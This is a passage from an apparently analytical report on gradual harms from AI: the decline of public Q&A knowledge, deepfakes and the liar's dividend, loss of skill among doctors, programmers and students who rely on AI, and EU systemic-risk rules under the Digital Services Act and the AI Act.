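The loss lasts in the sense that nobody can later read an answer that was never published. It also grows, because each new version of a program adds problems that the public archive does not cover. Unlike lead in a child's body, the gap can sometimes be removed, if someone writes a good guide. Rebuilding a community of experts who answer strangers for free would be harder.

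The shift from public forums to chatbots might make AI errors harder to correct. On a forum, one person who spots a bad answer can warn everyone who reads it later. If a chatbot gives the same bad answer to thousands of people separately, each of them has to notice the mistake on their own.

Public knowledge is also a backup for AI tools. If a cyberattack took the main chatbots offline for a month, engineers repairing a power station could still use a downloaded copy of Stack Overflow, but its answers might be several years out of date. This would matter more if the engineers could no longer solve the problem themselves, or could no longer tell whether a recorded instruction from a colleague was genuine. Nobody has tested how well people cope in such an outage. A simple experiment would give programmers faults in recent and older software, and measure how much longer the recent faults take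 to fix without AI tools than with them.

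## Fabricated media and trust in genuine evidence

Public information helps people only if they can tell whether it is genuine. AI can now produce convincing photographs, recordings and videos, often called *deepfakes*, of things that never happened. People may believe a fake or stop believing genuine evidence. In experiments, warnings about deepfakes have made people doubt real videos, and politicians have gained support by calling true reports fake. But there is little sign so far that this doubt lasts, or that AI caused the long decline of trust in the news.

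### How doubt can spread when few people are fooled

Suppose a genuine video shows a mayor taking a bribe. Residents previously thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the mayor was corrupt, which means odds of 1 to 9. The video should change those odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such a video if the mayor is corrupt ÷ chance of one if the mayor is honest)

Suppose residents initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that their mayor is guilty. When fakes are hard to make, perhaps 0.1 per cent of honest mayors would face a convincing fake video, so residents who see a convincing video can be 96 per cent sure of the mayor's guilt. If fakes become so easy to make that 5 per cent of honest mayors face one, the same video should leave residents only 31 per cent sure.

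This can happen even if nobody in the town has ever believed a fake, because the video loses most of its value as evidence once forgery is a realistic explanation for it. Even when fact-checkers expose a fake immediately, it reminds people how easy forgery is, so doubt could build up while each fake fails. This doubt benefits the corrupt mayor, an advantage that the legal scholars Chesney and Citron named the *liar's dividend*.

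People have already rejected genuine recordings as fake. When the Princess of Wales announced in a March 2024 video that she had cancer, some people on social media called it a deepfake (*Face Deepfakes* (2025)). *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης (2026)) describes similar reactions to genuine footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images but did not say which ones (Popular AI (2026), *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*). Some of the images were probably fake, but such a general accusation also casts doubt on the real ones.

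A false claim of forgery can help the person who makes it even if it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander on trial at the International Criminal Court who says that someone cloned his voice for a video in which he appears to give an unlawful order. The judges may reject the claim, but only after a delay and an expensive dispute between experts.

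### Experiments on the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician making an offensive or embarrassing remark. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none still in office. Some participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician called the report fake. One version said nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

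The table shows how much each statement increased support for the politician, compared with saying nothing. The text results combine four experiments, and the video results come from two.

| Politician's claim | After a text report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.17 standard deviations | No significant effect in 2021 or 2022 |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.21 standard deviations | No significant effect in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

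In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read a text report without a reply said they would not support the politician. When a reply claimed the report was fake, this fell to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

This dividend may have little to do with AI. In a separate experiment, calling the report fake increased support for the politician by 0.06 standard deviations more than a simple denial did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, and in these experiments claims of fakery worked best against written reports, which people can fake without AI.

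The video results are reassuring but old. The last of those experiments took place in November 2022, when few people had seen a good AI-generated video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested the claim again in early 2024 in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech and asked them to imagine that social media users were calling the politician drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was fake.

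However, only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings came from participants believing the video was fake. The apology may explain much of the rest, since it admitted the offence. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it does not contradict the earlier results as directly as it seems to. It still suggests that a video is no longer conclusive evidence.

### Warnings about deepfakes

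People hear about deepfakes far more often than they knowingly see one, so warnings might damage trust as much as the fakes do. In 2020, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this by placing a short warning above some political videos (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). The warning said that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said, but it did not say that the video below was fake.

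In the first experiment, with 1,396 people, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils before conventional cancer treatment. The warning raised people's suspicion of a deepfake of this speech by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and of the real version by 0.73 points (0.5 standard deviations). It did not make them any better at telling the two apart.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people, the warning increased the share who thought the clip was fake from 24 to 35 per cent, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on the full scale. It also caused a 14 percentage point drop in the share who correctly believed that Romney had once supported access to abortion. The researchers measured these effects within minutes. They chose a clip that would surprise viewers, so a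 warning might matter less for an ordinary speech.

In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed participants a genuine political speech about the European Union's climate policy, along with a false fact-check that called the speech either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both accusations made the speech less credible to participants, and the effect was still present three days later, but neither changed their opinion of the policy.

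The largest trial was at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in early 2025. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 17,199 readers to a quiz about which pictures AI had made or a quiz about where pictures came from. The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also reduced trust in social media platforms and news outlets, including the newspaper itself, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations (0.1 in an earlier version of the paper).

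A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern or trust. Its sample of 1,683 people was different and much smaller, but still large enough to detect a lasting rise in concern of the original size. The margin of error for trust in the newspaper was about 0.11 standard deviations, so the survey could have missed a lasting drop of 0.05. One quiz is also far less exposure than years of news about fakes.

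### How well people can spot fakes

People mostly can't recognise fakes easily, which gives them reason to doubt genuine evidence too. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026, and found that accuracy varied widely but tended to be close to chance. Readers who took a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz got 28 per cent of the answers right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. In research cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases.

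Video was easier for a while, but the difference is shrinking. For *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 made with three AI methods:

| Type of clip | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Real footage | 64% |
| AI animation of a still image | 79% |
| AI extension of a video beyond its original frame | 49% |
| AI video made from a text description | 43% |

Viewers judged most of the clips made from text to be real, and more than a third of the genuine footage to be fake. A corrupt mayor could exploit the second error. The sample was small, and a test in which half the clips are fake probably makes people more suspicious than they are while scrolling.

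People may be better at detecting AI-generated media together than alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum whose members work together to investigate suspicious pictures and videos. As the title suggests, this advantage may not last.

### What surveys of trust can show

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 32 per cent in 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed. By 2025 it was 28 per cent. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's annual survey, trust in news stayed at about 40 per cent from 2023 to 2025, while AI image and video generators were becoming common.

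These figures rule out AI as the cause of most of the American decline. They can't show how much AI contributed to the last few points, because political polarisation, politicians' attacks on journalists and changes in the media all happened over the same period. Even where the figures are flat, AI may have had an effect that something else offset.

The question is also too broad. Someone can distrust newspapers in general and still believe a video of a flood, or trust their newspaper and doubt every video a friend sends them. Researchers could learn more by showing a new sample of people the same mix of genuine and fake clips every year. If belief in both fell, people would be growing more suspicious. If only belief in the fakes fell, they would be getting better at spotting them.

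### Elections and healthy scepticism

Deepfakes mostly did not mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections, although many commentators had expected them to. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Deepfakes may not be unusually persuasive either. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that over 40 per cent of Americans in a study believed a fake video of a political scandal, but about as many believed the same story as a headline or an audio recording.

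The supply of fakes has grown since then. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything this British organisation checks. Fact-checkers look for suspicious material, so this does not mean that a quarter of online content is fake. Nor is the figure directly comparable with Meta's, which covered only elections. AI-generated campaign advertisements also spread before the US midterm elections of 2026, and Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reports experts' fears that voters would begin to doubt real footage. The calm of 2024 is still good evidence against the idea that a few deepfakes can easily swing an election, but it is much weaker evidence against a slow growth in doubt.

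Some of that doubt is reasonable. The residents in the bribery example should trust a video less once fakes are common, and someone who believes everything they see is easy to deceive. Scepticism helps if people direct it at fakes rather than genuine footage. The warnings tested by Ternovski and colleagues did not help people do this, but short lessons can do better. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of lesson on 1,200 Americans, including practice with feedback and demonstrations of common flaws. The lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. Lessons about visible flaws will need regular updates, because new models produce fewer of them.

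### Labels and trusted outlets

If people can find out where a picture came from (its *provenance*), they don't have to judge it by how it looks. An AI company can add a hidden watermark to everything its model produces. In October 2026, fact-checkers used such a watermark to show that a popular video of a police officer rescuing a bear cub came from OpenAI's tools (Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026)). But a video without a watermark may still be fake, because some models do not add one.

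The alternative is to mark genuine material. A camera or publisher can attach a digital signature, which lets anyone check who issued a file and whether it has changed since. An elections expert quoted in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) wants political campaigns to mark their authentic videos this way. This would help more with official announcements than with a bystander's video of police violence, unless ordinary phones signed their recordings too. Even then, a witness might not want a signature that could identify them.

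Labelling AI images also affects belief in unlabelled ones. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI images. In some groups, half of the AI images carried a label. The labels reduced belief in those images by 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in unlabelled images overall by 0.06. The increase seemed to be larger for genuine photographs than for unlabelled fakes, although the study was too small to be sure. If so, labels could partly reverse the loss of trust in real evidence, but if not, they would also make unlabelled fakes slightly more convincing.

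Knowing that a video is fake does not remove its influence. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that fake videos still affected people who had read and believed a warning. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage that fake scandal videos did to politicians' reputations. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which fact-checks did not undo all of the damage.

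A label also doesn't show whether the event in a video happened. In September 2026 an AI-generated video showed US Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance". Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) reported that the video was fake but that Vance had asked for another chance at a summit. A viewer who saw only the label might wrongly conclude that he had never said it.

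News organisations that check what happened still have a role. Readers who took the AI quiz at *Süddeutsche Zeitung* trusted the paper slightly less, yet visited it 2.5 per cent more over the next three days, and about a third fewer subscribers cancelled within five months. Campante and colleagues attribute this to a reliable source becoming more valuable when the alternatives get worse. But 94 per cent of these readers were already subscribers, and nearly all trusted the paper. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23 to 33 per cent of Americans who saw no claim of fakery said they trusted the media, and many of the others may have no outlet they trust.

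### Whether the doubt lasts and matters in a crisis

*Does AI cause the harm?* AI has made fakes cheap to produce and hard to recognise, and hearing about them makes people doubt genuine videos, at least briefly. But AI did not create the liar's dividend (the benefit liars get from calling genuine evidence fake) for written reports, and most of the decline in Americans' trust in the media came before AI fakes.

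*Does the harm persist, or grow with exposure?* The effect of one false accusation lasted at least three days, but participants showed no sign of extra concern a year after the newspaper quiz. Nobody has tested the effect of hundreds of warnings. Even if people forget each warning, the technology for faking recordings will remain, so they will still have good reason to doubt unsigned ones. This part of the harm will last unless provenance systems become common enough to remove that reason.

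In both Kasirzadeh's and Bales's scenarios, disinformation makes other harms worse or reduces the ability to recover. In at least one real case, in Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues. The country was already unstable, so the accusation was at most one of several causes.

The experiments mostly concern politicians' embarrassing remarks, where viewers lose nothing by being wrong. Someone who is only half convinced by a flood warning may still leave home, because staying could kill them. A government can also send the same warning through sirens, phone alerts and local officials, which would be much harder to fake together than a single video. This would protect most people even if they generally distrusted video, but not those who have stopped believing the government.

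## Doctors, programmers and students who rely on AI

In a long power cut or a cyberattack, a hospital depends on staff who can do by hand what software normally does. If AI gradually takes over this work, the staff's ability to do it themselves may decline without anyone noticing, because the results stay good as long as the software runs. Experiments show that people can learn less when a chatbot does a task for them. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have is much weaker.

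### Skill as a reserve

Suppose a hospital laboratory processes 600 tests a day with software, and its staff could process 300 by hand. After ten years with little practice, they could process only 150. The daily figures still show 600 tests, so nobody notices the decline. Then a cyberattack disables the software for two weeks. The backlog reaches 6,300 tests, instead of the 4,200 it would have reached with the staff's original skills. If the laboratory can later process 100 extra tests a day, it needs 63 days to catch up instead of 42. A second emergency in those extra three weeks would hit a hospital that had not yet recovered from the first.

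The numbers are invented, but they show how a lost skill could matter in the collapse scenarios without causing a shock. To detect the loss, someone has to test people without their tools, because comparing ordinary records is not enough. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so AI may not explain the gap.

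### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 in a trial that used it on some days and not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the days without AI to check whether the doctors' own performance had changed. They compared about three months before the software arrived with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, when doctors were still getting used to it.

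The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A hospital that compared only the last two columns would conclude that AI had improved detection, although the rate with AI was no higher than the doctors' own rate a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way.

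The fall may not have endangered many patients. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, though they were too rare for the study to rule out a difference.

The study also has weaknesses. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which left room for more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each examination took.

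Patients in the second period were also typically three years younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37 per cent of them.

The most basic problem is that nobody randomly chose which doctors would start using AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Chance may also have contributed, since the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, and unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have answered most of these objections. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose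 skills after using AI and found only this study.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

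Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was no different from their rate before AI once the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill wears off once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, and may have become less attentive on days without it. But the Polish result could have had another cause, or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps.

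A temporary loss would still matter in a sudden outage, when doctors have no time to readjust. The Norwegian figures are averages over a whole phase, so they do not show how well anyone did in the first few days.

### Learning with a chatbot

People who are still learning could be affected differently, because they may never acquire the skill. The best-known experiment is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practised maths problems, then took an exam without any help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version designed with teachers' help that guided them towards an answer, and the rest had only their notes and textbook.

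Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Those with the guided version did 127 per cent better than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam. Many users of the ordinary chatbot asked for solutions and copied them. They did not think they had learned less, Bastani and colleagues report, so asking people whether AI has weakened their skills may not reveal that it has.

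People at work can also learn less when they rely on AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

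Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
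| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the first three rows did about as well as those without AI. However, the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may already have been more curious or more capable. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not show what anyone remembered a month later.

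### Why some AI tutors help

Several trials have found that AI can improve learning. The largest covered 7,200 students at 19 universities (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). Lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. Most of the lecturers made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Students' scores on exams taken without AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations.

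Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks among 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Teachers planned and led the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs with Google's chatbot, which gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its messages. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

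An AI tutor that withholds answers does not help much if students ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of an online maths programme with such a tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same programme without AI. The typical student sent the tutor a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

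Restricting students' use of AI can even hinder their learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an economics exam. Some could use it freely, while others had to read the material on their own first. Students with free access did 0.21 standard deviations better than those with restricted access, according to a summary on the blog 190researchblog. The students were paid for good exam results, so they had little reason to let the tutor think for them.

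In most of these trials, people learned more when they used AI to understand a problem they were working on than when they used it to avoid the work. Teachers can encourage the first kind of use, but people at work are often under pressure to finish quickly. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were told to work as fast as they could, which is closer to an ordinary job than to a lesson.

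### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines faced this problem long before chatbots. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerned about overreliance on autopilot, recommended that pilots use it less. US airlines must now train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to recover from a stall. Flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread, so the aim was to keep the autopilot while preserving pilots' ability to fly without it.

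Hospitals could copy this, but switching the software off now and then may not be enough. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Pilots practise in a simulator, where an instructor can introduce equipment failures and correct their mistakes. Doctors could similarly search recorded colonoscopies for known adenomas, with no risk to patients, and find out immediately which ones they had missed.

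Practice takes up paid working time, so an employer that skips it saves money every year until something fails. Much of the resulting harm falls on patients and other hospitals. Airlines accept the expense partly because regulators make all of them pay it, and hospitals would probably need a similar rule.

### Skills a society can afford to lose

Most people who own a calculator could forget long division without harm. Calculators are cheap, they work without the internet, and if one breaks, the others still work. A rough estimate is enough to catch a large error. Anyone who needs long division again can relearn it from a book in an afternoon.

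Losing a skill is more dangerous when a single failure could disable everyone's tools, when people would need the skill within hours, and when it takes years to learn. For example, engineers need to restart a power grid quickly after a total blackout, and the blackout itself may have cut off the AI tools they normally use. A country needs enough engineers in the right places who can do this without AI, though not every engineer has to be able to.

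By this standard, colonoscopy is a poor example of a skill that protects civilisation. If doctors became worse at detecting cancers, more patients could die, but most colonoscopies can be postponed for a few weeks during an emergency. It would be much more dangerous if emergency staff could no longer choose a drug dose without software.

The backup for an AI system can sometimes be another AI system rather than a person. A hospital could keep a second model on its own computers, with its own power supply, and use it if the main service failed. This would help in an internet outage, but not if both models had the same fault and nobody on the ward could recognise it.

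### Whether the reserve is shrinking

The trials with Turkish students and with programmers show that AI reduces learning in some circumstances. Other trials found gains, so the effect depends on how people use AI. For experienced professionals, one study without a control group found a loss and a later trial found none.

Nobody knows how long the losses last. The Norwegian results suggest that doctors who already have a skill keep it or quickly regain it. But the workforce could still lose the skill as they retire and are replaced by people who never learned it. If careers last 40 years and training stops covering unaided work, about 2.5 per cent of the workforce is replaced each year. After 20 years half the workforce would lack the skill, and the people who could teach it would be in the second half of their careers. This has not happened in colonoscopy, and there is slight evidence against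 it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors, but found that those who had trained with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies.

*Does it make other harms worse, or reduce the ability to recover?* Of the harms considered so far, this one has the most direct link to recovery, because a society that cannot work without its tools will take longer to repair them. It would also make AI errors more harmful, since the programmers who relied on AI were worst at finding mistakes. But the experiments measured exam scores, quiz answers and polyp detection, not whether a hospital or power company that has used AI for years copes worse when the AI fails. AI tutoring could also increase the number of people with these skills in places such as Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce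 and many people never had the chance to learn them.

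## European rules on systemic risk and the problem of judging each step alone

One hospital buying software to read scans adds almost nothing to the risk of a collapse. A cautious government could approve thousands of such steps and end up with a total risk it would never have accepted. Philosophers disagree about whether precaution can prevent this. The European Union has passed two laws on "systemic risk", the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online platforms and the AI Act, which in practice determine how much a company must consider at once.

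### A thousand small decisions

Under the *precautionary principle*, very roughly, a decision-maker should not choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm, even if it would also bring large benefits. In *Time for Caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that anyone applying the principle must first decide whether to judge a single choice or a whole series of choices.

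Suppose a government refuses to approve any AI product with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies ask to release 1,000 products, one after another, and each adds a 0.01 per cent chance. Each product's risk is one-hundredth of the limit, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 9.5 per cent (1 minus 0.9999 to the power of 1,000).

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Thoma's point to argue that the precautionary principle may not lead governments to restrict AI. If officials judge one product at a time, the principle may even support approving it, since the risk is tiny and the product might improve medical care. The principle probably supports caution if they judge all the products together, but it does not specify which approach is right. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose between the two for other reasons,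 and their record on climate change suggests that they will think short-term.

Vredenburgh was responding to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban powerful AI. Vredenburgh finds this less convincing when harm accumulates gradually. A system can lose resilience for years without an accident, so nothing prompts anyone to act until it is very fragile.

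### Whether a vague limit can still work

Cappelen and colleagues reply that Vredenburgh is right about politics, but that an ideal decision-maker would still ban AI development at some point, for two reasons. First, this year's development makes next year's more likely, because society comes to depend on AI and finds it harder to stop. A decision-maker should count that future risk as part of today's choice. Second, the total risk rises every year, so at some point it must exceed the limit, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

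The first reason helps only if each step makes many others happen. Suppose releasing one product raises the chance of each of ten later releases from 50 to 100 per cent. That adds about 0.05 per cent to the product's own risk of 0.01 per cent, and the total is still far below the limit of 1 per cent. To reach the limit, a single release would have to cause about a hundred more. This approach could also count the same risk more than once, because the risk from the last product would appear in the assessment of every product that made it more likely.

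The second reason is stronger, but it depends on someone being able to add up the risks. In the example, the total passes the 1 per cent limit with the 101st product. If each product's true risk could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the total might pass the limit as early as the 11th product or as late as the 1,006th. Any company between those two points could reasonably argue that its product makes no difference.

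The limit may also be vague. Just as no single grain turns some sand into a heap, there may be no exact probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. In that case, Cappelen and colleagues can say that the total risk is acceptable after ten products and unacceptable after a thousand, but that no particular product takes it over the limit.

Governments often deal with vagueness by choosing an exact number. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but the limit has to be set somewhere. A government could similarly set one limit for all AI products combined and stop approving new ones once they reach it, as British Columbia did when it capped new land disturbance from oil and gas. The first company over the limit could fairly complain that its product was no worse than the one before. The government would also have to count the benefits of the whole series,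 since refusing a thousand products could mean losing many useful ones.

An exact limit in one region would not control the total harm worldwide. Cappelen and colleagues note that a European ban would probably do little to reduce that total if the United States and China continued the banned activity.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest DSA rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law does not define systemic risk. Instead it lists four categories that every assessment must include:

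- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. A company might redesign a feature, change how it ranks posts or cooperate with other platforms. Independent auditors check its compliance every year, and the company must publish its risk assessment.

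The first reports came out in late 2024. A typical report rates each risk by its severity and probability, describes the company's safeguards and concludes that a smaller risk remains. The company judges the damage from an activity it wants to continue, as a gas company does in an environmental assessment of a well.

### What the Commission has found so far

The European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, spent much of 2026 investigating addictive design. In February it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law, partly because its infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle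 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

The most relevant findings, from 6 November, concern TikTok's main feed. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls this a "rabbit hole", which can harm mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

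Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials said such videos, for example about what someone eats in a day, could seem harmless individually but do damage through repetition (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Reviewing one video at a time would miss this damage, so the Commission judged a user's whole sequence of videos.

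The Commission also criticised TikTok's risk assessment. TikTok had identified some of the problems itself, but the Commission said it had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. TikTok's tools for varying the feed did not work, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users say they want, and to rely less on how long they watch.

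Officials had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They are keeping their test methods secret so that companies can't cheat, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. TikTok may already have better evidence. According to an internal review described by Martin, the company used about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, who didn't receive changes meant to reduce repeated exposure. If TikTok chose them at random, comparing them with other users could show how much the changes helped, although the company left the control group exposed to a harm it already suspected.

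All these findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue. TikTok settled an earlier case in 2024 with a binding promise to withdraw a scheme that rewarded people in the EU for watching videos.

Dealing with one company at a time is slow. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding rules on the design of all such platforms. The Commission proposed one such rule in September 2026 as part of its KIDS Act. The rule would stop platforms from relying only on engagement when they recommend content to children, but it has not become law.

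### The AI Act and the most advanced models

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in a way that excludes many slow harms. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, break the definition into three requirements:

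1. The risk must be significant for something such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
3. It must be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company whose model qualifies must assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

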